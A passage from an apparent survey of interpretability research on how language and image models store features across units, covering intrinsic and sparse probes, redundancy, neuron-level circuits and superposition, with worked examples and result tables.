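The relation is approximate because the expected loss is estimated from a finite sample. The sample must contain only words the probe wasn't trained on, since a probe that had memorised its training words could have almost no loss on them.

Suppose past and present are equally common, so that tense has 1 bit of entropy. A probe that always gives 0.8 to the correct tense has a loss of 0.32 bits, which shows that the units carry at least 0.68 bits of information about tense. A second probe is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.9999. Each mistake has a loss of 13.3 bits, so the average loss is 1.33 bits and the bound is −0.33 bits. This bound is true but useless, because mutual information is never negative. The probe's accuracy alone would not reveal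 this problem.

Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one value is much more common than the others. For Latin, the Gaussian probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the bound on mutual information was roughly zero.

### Thirty-five units in BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to 36 languages, using sentences with grammatical labels for each word. They compared the final layer of a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They selected up to 50 units on one part of the data and scored them on another. Each score was the bound divided by the property's entropy, so a score of 1 would mean that the units determine the property completely.

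Averaged over languages and properties, the best two fastText units scored 0.306, about twice the score of the best two BERT units. With 50 units, the difference shrank to 0.053. Scores rose little after about 10 units in fastText and about 35 in BERT. English tense was among the more concentrated properties in BERT, where two units largely separated past from present.

The exceptions included the Indic languages, where BERT was already ahead of fastText with two units. BERT also scored higher than fastText on animacy, gender and number when each model had 50 units.

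Thirty-five units is the point where an average curve flattens, not the size of the smallest set that reaches a fixed target. The flattening may be partly an artifact of the probe. The researchers report that the raw bound often fell after a certain number of units because the Gaussian described the extra units badly. Adding units can't reduce the true information, so they plotted the highest bound found so far, which turns such a fall into a plateau.

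The difference between fastText and BERT is smaller as a share of vector size. Ten units are 3.3% of a standard 300-unit fastText vector, and 35 units are 4.6% of BERT's 768. BERT's vector also has to represent the word's context. A word like "make" can be singular or plural depending on its subject, and fastText has only one vector for both.

### What the Gaussian probe detects in the test codes

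The table shows the Gaussian bound for the four test codes, in bits, as the greedy search adds units. The values assume plenty of data and a little noise in each unit, so that no variance is exactly zero.

| Code | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copies | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

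The estimates for the noisy copies are within 0.01 bits of the true values, although the values of binary units are far from normally distributed. The local and copied codes have identical curves because the search gains no information after selecting the first copy. Intrinsic probing can therefore estimate a reading count but not a removal count, and the 35 units in BERT may have substitutes elsewhere in the layer.

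For the parity code, the probe gets no information about the stored bit, even with all four units. Each unit is on half the time whichever value the bit has, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. Any two units are independent, so their covariance is 0. The two Gaussians are therefore identical, and the probe gives each value a probability of one half on every input. Its loss is 1 bit and its bound is 0, although the four units together determine the stored bit.

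When a bit is encoded as the parity of only two units, the units always match for one value of the bit and always differ for the other. Their covariance is therefore +0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other, a difference that a Gaussian probe can use but a linear probe can't. The greedy search may still miss the pair because neither unit is informative on its own.

Real activations can break the Gaussian assumption in less extreme ways. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe did not favour two fastText units that were informative about number in Portuguese, because the units' joint distribution was far from Gaussian. They found the pair only by fitting a more flexible mixture of distributions. They reply that a poor fit loosens their lower bound, so the selected units hold at least as much information as reported. This is a good defence of the reported amounts, but it doesn't justify the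 choice of units or the claim that 35 are needed.

### Training one probe on many subsets

Stańczak and colleagues removed the Gaussian assumption and used an ordinary linear classifier as their probe. At each training step, they draw a random subset of units, set the rest to zero and adjust the weights to predict the property from what remains. They can then use the same weights to score any subset. Dalvi and colleagues' probe is the special case in which the subset is always the whole layer.

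The subset $C$ is a latent variable, meaning one that the data doesn't record. Ideally, training would maximise the likelihood of the labels summed over every possible subset. Since that sum has $2^{768}$ terms, they maximise a lower bound on it instead,

$$\log \sum_{C} p_\theta(v, C \mid h) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_\theta(v, C \mid h)\right] + H(q),$$

where $q$ is a distribution over subsets that the probe learns along with its weights $\theta$. The entropy term $H(q)$ keeps $q$ from settling on a few favourite subsets.

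They tried two forms of $q$. In Poisson sampling, each unit is included independently, with its own learned probability. In conditional Poisson sampling, the probe first draws a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then draws a subset of that size. The second form ensures that the probe is also trained on small subsets.

The researchers tested the probes on 29 language–property pairs from six languages, using multilingual BERT. For each subset size, they drew 100 random subsets and calculated the bound as a share of the property's entropy. The averages were:

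| Probe | 10 units | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

The large negative numbers come from overconfidence, as with the second probe above. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the new ones. The averages also make its failures look more consistent than they were. Conditional Poisson beat it in only half the comparisons with 10 units, 58% with 50 units and 99% with 250. The linear probe did best on the full layer, the only case it was trained for.

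When the researchers used greedy selection instead of random subsets, the Gaussian probe gave a slightly higher bound for the first few units, but the new probes gave much higher bounds after that. This supports the suspicion that the Gaussian probe, not BERT, caused part of the plateau at 35 units.

The latent-variable probe has the opposite bias. It makes a property look more dispersed than it is, because one probe shared across all subsets misses proportionally more in small ones. For six of the pairs, the researchers also retrained a separate probe for every subset, which took hours instead of minutes. With 10 units, the shared probe scored 0.04 and the retrained one 0.10. The scores were 0.21 and 0.36 with 50 units, and 0.58 and 0.70 with 250.

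Gender was easier to read in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, where the data had three and the curves rose more slowly. The same units tended to be informative in several languages. The 30 most informative units for number overlapped significantly among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic, whereas two random sets of 30 would share only about one unit.

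### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe could succeed because it learned the task from its training data, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for this. The experimenter gives every word type a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the language model can't have represented these labels, any success comes from the probe memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

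Antverg and Belinkov found that, beyond a certain number of units, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one, regardless of which ranking was used to choose the units. Memorisation helps most with parts of speech, because there are few pronouns, determiners and other function words. It should be less of a problem with small sets of units. With 10 units, the Gaussian probe has 65 parameters per value, compared with about 296,000 for the whole layer, so it has much less capacity to memorise words.

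Voita and Titov proposed description length as an alternative in 2020. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to teach that person the classifier. In one version, the sender trains a probe on the first batch of examples, adds its loss on the next batch to the total, then adds that batch to the training data and continues. A probe that finds a simple rule early needs far fewer bits than one that has to memorise individual words.

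Usable information addresses a more basic problem, which is that an ideal decoder could recover nearly all the information about tense from almost any single unit in BERT, as it could from the unrounded activations of the small classifiers. A lower bound of 0.3 on that information is correct but doesn't show how concentrated tense is across units.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues defined usable information as the reduction in loss that the best classifier in a chosen family achieves when it is given the activations. The amount depends on the family, so the parity code has 1 bit of usable information for an ideal decoder and none for a Gaussian one. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, because processing may turn a code that the family can't decode into one that it can. The curves for BERT are probably best interpreted as estimates of the information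 that a Gaussian or linear decoder could extract from a set of units.

### Good probes, good rankings and units the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov object that the usual test measures the ranking and the probe together. It evaluates a method's ranking of the units with that same method's probe, so high accuracy could come from a good ranking or from a strong probe that would do well with almost any units.

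They separated the two by pairing each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. Besides those methods' own rankings, they tested a simple one called Probeless, which ranks units by how much their average activation differs between values of the property, largest difference first. They also included random and reversed rankings. The comparison covered nine languages and 13 properties in three layers, for 156 combinations.

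In almost half of these, every ranking did better than random and every reversed ranking did worse, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better whichever ranking was used. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed units than the linear probe did with its own best ones, and sometimes the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way. For a given probe, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of units and the linear ranking for large ones. This objection therefore applies more to the accuracy figures than to the search for a few informative units in BERT.

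Their other objection is that a unit may contain information that the model never uses. To test this, they changed the activations and checked which word BERT then predicted. Setting units to zero, which a later section examines in detail, had little effect. They instead shifted each selected unit from its average for one value towards its average for another, such as from masculine to feminine, with larger shifts for higher-ranked units. A shift succeeded if the predicted word kept its dictionary form but its value for the property changed, as when "makes" becomes "made".

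The table gives layer 2 success rates at the point where changing more units stopped improving them, with the number of units changed in brackets.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was best at finding a few readable units but worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same, and that Probeless tends to select the units BERT uses.

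The first conclusion is well supported, but the test favours Probeless. The size of each shift is proportional to the difference between a unit's averages, which is also what Probeless ranks by, so for a given number of units Probeless tends to move the activations furthest. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference between the averages for the top unit, so they show that the units can change BERT's prediction, but they don't show that BERT normally relies on them.

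### Grammar in current language models

Later studies use models with billions of parameters. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined seven open models using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose activation magnitude differed most reliably within the pairs. When they selected units separately on two halves of the data, the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with 1% by chance.

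The selected units also overlapped across different kinds of agreement, including those between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and its antecedent. Phenomena from different agreement categories shared 15% to 23% of their units, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. Because the researchers fixed the size of each set at 1%, these results show that the units are consistent, but not how few would be enough. The method also scores one unit at a time, so it would miss a parity code. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a count in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, where a probe of grammaticality works well with about ten chosen units.

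In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested in 12 models whether single units are the right place to look for linguistic features. For each feature, they found the unit that correlated with it best and measured that correlation on new examples. They then repeated this after randomly rotating the axes of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

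The original units did better on average than rotated axes for every kind of feature, though not in every model. The advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses. Linear probes also put more of their weight on a few units with the original axes than with rotated ones. So the concentration that researchers find in single units is partly real, and training seems to produce most of it. In a set of Pythia models, the advantage was close to zero at the start of training and then grew.

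But the best possible rotation did far better than the original axes in all 12 models and for every feature. For a single yes-or-no feature, finding that rotation means turning one axis to the direction a linear probe would use. The gap therefore shows that a grammatical feature can lie close to a single direction even when reading it from the original axes takes many units. A count such as BERT's 35 depends on the axes as well as the probe.

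Partly for this reason, recent work often looks for directions with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained them on activations from Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found that many languages often share directions for number, gender and tense. Removing only the shared directions reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance. This extends the finding by Stańczak and colleagues that the units multilingual BERT uses for grammar overlap between languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) still uses the older method, applying an intrinsic probe to BLOOM, a multilingual model, at successive points in its training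 and measuring how much the selected units overlap between languages.

Directions can also encode information that a model doesn't use. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". Removing the directions for "plural" from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The directions for "singular" had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Plural nouns also activated more directions than the verb depended on, so a probe for number could rely on directions that don't affect agreement.

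## Small chosen sets and random sets of neurons in larger models

In BERT's final layer, about 35 of the 768 units, chosen by a search for the best ones, held most of the grammatical information that a Gaussian probe could use. Other researchers found that a random fifth of a layer can be nearly as good as the whole layer. These findings seem to conflict. If a few units hold a feature, a random draw should usually miss them, and if almost any draw works, it's unclear why a search should matter.

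The same layer can allow a feature to be read from either a small chosen set of units or a random set. Suppose 1,000 units include one exact copy of a bit and 999 noisy copies, each wrong a quarter of the time. A search finds the exact copy, so the reading count is 1. Fifteen random units will almost never include that copy, but a majority vote among them is right 98% of the time. The table compares this mixed layer with the four test codes, enlarged to 1,000 units. It shows how often an ideal reader gets the bit right, averaged over many random draws.

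| Code | Best single unit | 15 random units | 200 random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100% | 51% | 60% |
| Copied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy copies | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| One exact copy, 999 noisy | 100% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the bit can be recovered from small random sets of units, it can't be in the local code. Recovering it from one chosen unit leaves open what the other 999 hold, which could be anything from no information about the bit to 999 more copies of it.

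### Probes limited to k neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for small sets of neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and adds weighted sums of the results back to the stream. The paper uses "neuron" more narrowly than the BERT studies do, to mean one of the values just after the nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each sum separately, these neurons have a privileged basis. BERT's 768 units are entries of the residual stream itself, where there is less reason to expect features in single units. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 MLP neurons per layer and the largest has 16,384.

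A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero weights. To train one, the researchers first record the neurons' activations on labelled text. For properties of a whole passage, such as its language, they average the activations over the passage. They keep only the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the feature. For small $k$, an exact algorithm finds the provably best set among these candidates. For larger $k$, they train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat, going from 256 neurons down to one. On new text, they measure the final probe's F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

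Earlier rankings might have missed a better set of the same size. The exact search removes that doubt, but the initial filter would still discard every unit of a parity code.

The researchers tested over 100 yes-or-no features in ten families, including the language of parliamentary speeches, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, LaTeX markup, compound words, and facts about people such as occupation and gender. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same accuracy, but this depended on the feature family. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and compound words showed little change, and for some very simple text features the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

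Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that would have opposite effects on how many neurons a probe needs as models grow. A larger model can dedicate a neuron to a feature that a smaller one represents poorly or not at all. It can also split one broad feature among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalised for emphasis online. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

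Some features were not concentrated in any small set of neurons. A probe predicting whether a factual statement was false kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy on the best layer. The researchers suspect that the probe was detecting the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

### A French neuron and "social security"

The clearest single neurons were in the middle layers and responded to particular kinds of text. One was active on French and another on US patent documents. A third responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which also use it.

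Even these neurons didn't match their labels exactly. The French neuron also responded to French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons were inactive on comments in the code. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings. The test's random sample of non-title words included too few of these headings to lower the score much.

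The results were different for compound words. The model receives "social security" as two separate pieces of text, and the meaning depends on seeing them together. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to such a pair but not to either word with a different partner. For each of 21 compounds, they found many single neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. But these neurons were polysemantic, and on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", adding the activations of three such neurons in one early layer was enough to identify the phrase. Other phrases might activate one or two of them strongly, but among the phrases the researchers observed, only "social security" activated all three enough to give a high sum.

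The researchers interpret this as superposition, since a model needs to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. Low accuracy with one neuron and high accuracy with three isn't enough to establish superposition, because composition gives the same result. If separate neurons represent "living", "female" and "footballer", a probe for living female footballers also needs all three. They therefore checked what each neuron responded to on its own.

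The compound-word probe results also resemble the mixed layer in the table. Usually one to five neurons did notably better than the rest, but each of the 50 best candidates still had a high F1 score when used alone. These candidates also did better than 50 random mixtures of the layer's neurons, so it was meaningful to examine neurons individually.

### What a low reading count leaves open

A low reading count means that a few identified neurons are enough to detect the feature on the kind of text tested. These neurons can serve as a monitor, or as a starting point for finding out how the model computes the feature. The result doesn't show that the feature is absent from other neurons, because a sparse probe, like the greedy searches in BERT, gains nothing from a second copy of it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the neurons found and searching again. Repeating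 this until the probes fail would estimate the removal count, at least for a linear reader.

In the same study, fixing the French neuron at zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's average prediction loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, although the neuron was still a good detector of French. Removing single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, also had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. Other neurons may have held the same information, or these neurons may only have responded to a fact the model had already computed elsewhere.

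### Dropping neurons from BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a language model they could discard. They used BERT and XLNet, a similar model with a different training objective. Both models have an embedding layer and 12 other layers, each with 768 units, for a total of 9,984 units per model.

They first grouped units whose activations rose and fell together, or in exactly opposite ways, across many words. They then kept one randomly chosen unit from each group and trained classifiers on only those units. With fairly loose groups, this removed 85% of BERT's units, and average accuracy on 11 language tasks fell only from 88.3% to 88.2%.

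They report a 92% reduction for XLNet, but that figure averages the unit counts for only the four tasks that label individual words. Over all 11 tasks, the reduction in their detailed results is 85%, the same as for BERT. This weakens the case that XLNet has more redundancy between units.

Much of the 85% may also come from copying between layers. On the word-level tasks, about 790 groups remained in BERT and 830 in XLNet, close to the 768 units in a single layer. With slightly looser groups, both numbers fell to between 750 and 780. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so unit 12 in one layer will tend to correlate with unit 12 in the next. If most groups consist of the same unit in successive layers, one can drop about twelve-thirteenths of the model's units and still keep one copy of each unit in a layer. Using much tighter groups, Dalvi and colleagues found that about 95% contained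 only units from the same layer or neighbouring ones, but this doesn't separate copying between layers from redundancy within a layer.

Their second method also drops units that are irrelevant to a task. They ranked all 9,984 units by the weights of a linear classifier and found the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy. The table shows some of the results for BERT.

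| Task | Units kept | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, kept units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 290 | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 330 | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 750 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Sentiment of a review | 30 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Whether two questions match | 10 | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 320 | 69.7% | 68.6% |

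Dalvi and colleagues suggest that word-level tasks need more units because the model must store knowledge about every word, whereas it can condense a sentence into a few high-level features. They also fine-tuned the model on each sentence-level task before measuring it, but not on the word-level tasks. Training a model to answer one yes-or-no question is likely to concentrate the answer in a few units, so the ten units for matching questions don't show how concentrated that information was in the original BERT. The result in the last row is also less certain than the others because its test set has only 277 examples.

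### Random subsets of a layer

The previous experiments chose units by correlation or by weight. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested whether this selection is necessary. They took 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and drew random subsets of units from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They then trained a linear probe on each subset to classify images from other datasets.

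They define diffused redundancy as the fraction of units one can drop at random and still keep a share $\delta$ of the full layer's accuracy on average:

$$DR = 1 - \frac{f}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of units in the layer and $f$ is the smallest size of random subset that meets the target. They drew five subsets of each size. In ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, a random 20% of the 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

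Converting their scores into numbers of units makes the models easier to compare. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen units are enough to reach 90% of the full accuracy. The number of classes in each dataset is in brackets.

| Model | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10) | Pet breeds (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
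| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

For CIFAR-10, the layers differ more than tenfold in width, but the number of units needed varies only between about 100 and 200. Diffused redundancy is higher in the wider layers partly because the same 100 to 200 units are a smaller fraction of the total. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower penultimate layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared. With only eight units, the probe needed about 90% of the layer.

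How many units a layer can lose at random and still do nearly as well depends on the task as much as on the model. ResNet50 can lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on flowers. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet had more redundancy, as did networks trained to resist deliberately altered images. Dropout made almost no difference at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, although in Sardar and colleagues' small digit classifiers it had made individual units carry information about more digits.

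Nanda and colleagues argue that the information is spread throughout the layer because accuracy varies little between random draws of units. This is a good test for a single bit, because a local code would give perfect accuracy on some draws and chance on others. The test is weaker for a task with many classes. If each of 100 classes had its own private units, a random half of the layer would always lose roughly half the classes, and accuracy would hardly vary between draws. They also found that dropping units reduced accuracy mostly in a few classes. Those classes may depend on fewer units, or they may be harder to recognise. In either case, a small loss in average accuracy can mean a large loss for one kind of image.

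### Dropping units and projecting

A random subset of units might work simply because the task needs fewer dimensions than the layer has. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing probes on $k$ random units with probes on a random projection of the layer, which consists of $k$ random weighted sums of all its units. Both kinds of probe have $k$ inputs, but the probes on random units did significantly better.

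The two methods handle variation unrelated to the task differently. Suppose three units copy a bit as $+1$ or $-1$, and a fourth takes large random values. Keeping one unit at random gives the bit three times out of four. One random weighted sum usually hides the bit, because the fourth unit dominates the sum. If all four units are noisy copies instead, neither method has an advantage. A random unit and a random sum have the same signal-to-noise ratio on average, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

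For an unrestricted linear probe, projecting a layer onto $k$ random directions is equivalent to rotating its axes at random and keeping $k$ of the new units. The gap between the two methods is therefore evidence that the original units matter, as in de Varda and colleagues' rotation test of language models. But a layer can have meaningful units and still spread a feature over many of them.

Nanda and colleagues also compared random units with the layer's top principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The components did better when the number used was below about 20% of the layer's width. Above that, random units did almost as well, which suggests that they capture most of the variation that any set of that many dimensions could. This is often enough to recognise broad classes, but the units may still miss a rare feature that contributes little to the variation.

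### Shared information and memorisation

Redundancy protects a feature against the loss of units, but a network can also become redundant by learning a shortcut. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) sorted neurons' activations into bins, then calculated the entropy of each neuron's activity over many inputs and the mutual information between pairs of neurons.

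In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label in a chosen share of the training images. As that share rose, the networks relied more on colour and did worse on test images where colour didn't predict the label. The neurons' entropy fell and their mutual information rose, as expected if many of them responded to the same simple cue.

Random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual images, had the opposite effect. As their share grew, entropy rose and mutual information fell. The researchers found the same two patterns in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when they trained it on film reviews in which certain adjectives had a misleading link to the label, or on reviews with shuffled labels.

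They then ranked the networks by each measure and correlated the rankings with the networks' accuracy on test data, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 1.0 for the digits, both with colours and with shuffled labels, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the film reviews. On a more natural problem, in which RoBERTa predicts people's occupations from biographies and may rely on gender, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.60 depending on how they measured bias.

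Using the measures therefore requires knowing which kind of memorisation to expect or having a comparable network that is known to generalise. Bansal and colleagues state this limit and add that values can't be compared between networks of different capacity. A network that memorises in both ways might also look normal, because the two kinds shift each measure in opposite directions.

Neither measure refers to a particular feature. In both the local and parity test codes, every unit is an independent coin flip, so the measures give the same values for both: 1 bit of entropy per unit and no shared information per pair. Units in the copied code also have 1 bit of entropy each, but every pair shares 1 bit. The noisy copies share only 0.05 bits per pair. A layer can therefore hold a feature very redundantly, in the sense that random subsets of units work well, while its pairs of units share little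 information.

### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1

Probes show where one can read a feature, but a circuit is a set of components the model uses to produce a behaviour. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) gave the usual reason for not building circuits from neurons, which is that interpretable features usually combine extremely many neurons, so the circuits would be too large to study. Researchers therefore turned to learned replacements for neurons, such as sparse autoencoders.

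Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They examined how Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, selects between verbs such as "is" and "are" after openings like "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural examples to find the circuit and another 40 to test it.

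They score a neuron by how much its activation changes between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that change affects the choice of verb. They make this estimate in a single backward pass, after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. The circuit consists of the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, counting the same neuron separately at each word position.

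To test a circuit $C$, they keep its activations and fix everything outside it at its average value. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that all the components are fixed. A faithful circuit scores close to 1. They then reverse the test by fixing the circuit and keeping everything else. This second score should be close to 0. They call it completeness, but it has no connection with Eastwood and Williams's score of the same name.

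About 200 neurons gave nearly ideal results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features need about as many components, but neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. With an older scoring method, circuits built from the MLP's outputs, which are weighted sums of its activations added to the residual stream, had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations themselves. This difference is expected if the nonlinear function gives only the activations a privileged basis.

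A sparse probe doesn't show whether the model also uses other neurons for the same choice of verb. The second test addresses this, because if the model did, fixing the 200 neurons would have left much of its preference intact. The first test is also stricter than probing. If the next layer averages four copies of a feature, a probe needs only one of them. Keeping one copy and fixing the other three would preserve only a quarter of the effect, so a faithful circuit has to include all four.

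These results don't show that Llama encodes grammatical number in only 200 neurons. Other neurons may hold the same information without affecting this choice of verb, and fixing activations at their averages preserves everything that the test sentences have in common. Arora and colleagues report similar results in two Gemma 2 models, and when they score neurons without paired sentences. They also tested a task that gives a city and asks for the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, identifying the state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons.

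Another approach is to train models to have small circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but sparser weights also make the models less capable. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that for some behaviours, the neurons of an ordinary model already form circuits small enough to study.

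## Superposition, or more features than units

Gurnee and colleagues could only infer that their "social security" neurons were in superposition, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model. Researchers have tried to get around this problem either by building small networks whose features they choose themselves, or by estimating a trained network's features with a sparse autoencoder and then counting them.

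### A toy model with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to pass a list of $n$ numbers through a layer of $m$ units, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and rebuild the list on the other side. Each number is a feature. It is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model is

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

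When feature $i$ is active, it adds to the layer's activations in the direction $w_i$, which is column $i$ of the matrix $W$. To rebuild the feature, the model takes the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with 0. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers assign.

An example with two features and one unit shows why the ReLU matters. The weights are $+1$ and $-1$, and there is no bias. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the unit's value is 0.8 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both outputs match their features. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the unit's value is 0.3 and the outputs after the ReLU are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, this failure happens on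 1% of inputs.

Without the ReLU, overlap is never worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues write the loss of that linear model as roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum shrinks as the model represents more features at full length, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. The best linear model keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, so sparse features can share space cheaply.

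Models trained on five features with two units stored more of the features as they became sparser. When features were always active, the models stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model and counts its represented features with the participation ratio of the directions' lengths. If the count is at most $m$, the directions need not overlap. If it is between $m$ and $n$, the directions overlap and the model still leaves out some features. The paper calls this case partial representation.

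### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including $i$ itself, project onto feature $i$'s direction. A feature that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$.

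The pentagon has five feature directions of length 1 in two dimensions. Each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the remaining two, with cosines of 0.309 and −0.809. The denominator is $1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature gets $1/2.5 = 2/5$ of a dimension. The five shares add up to the two available dimensions.

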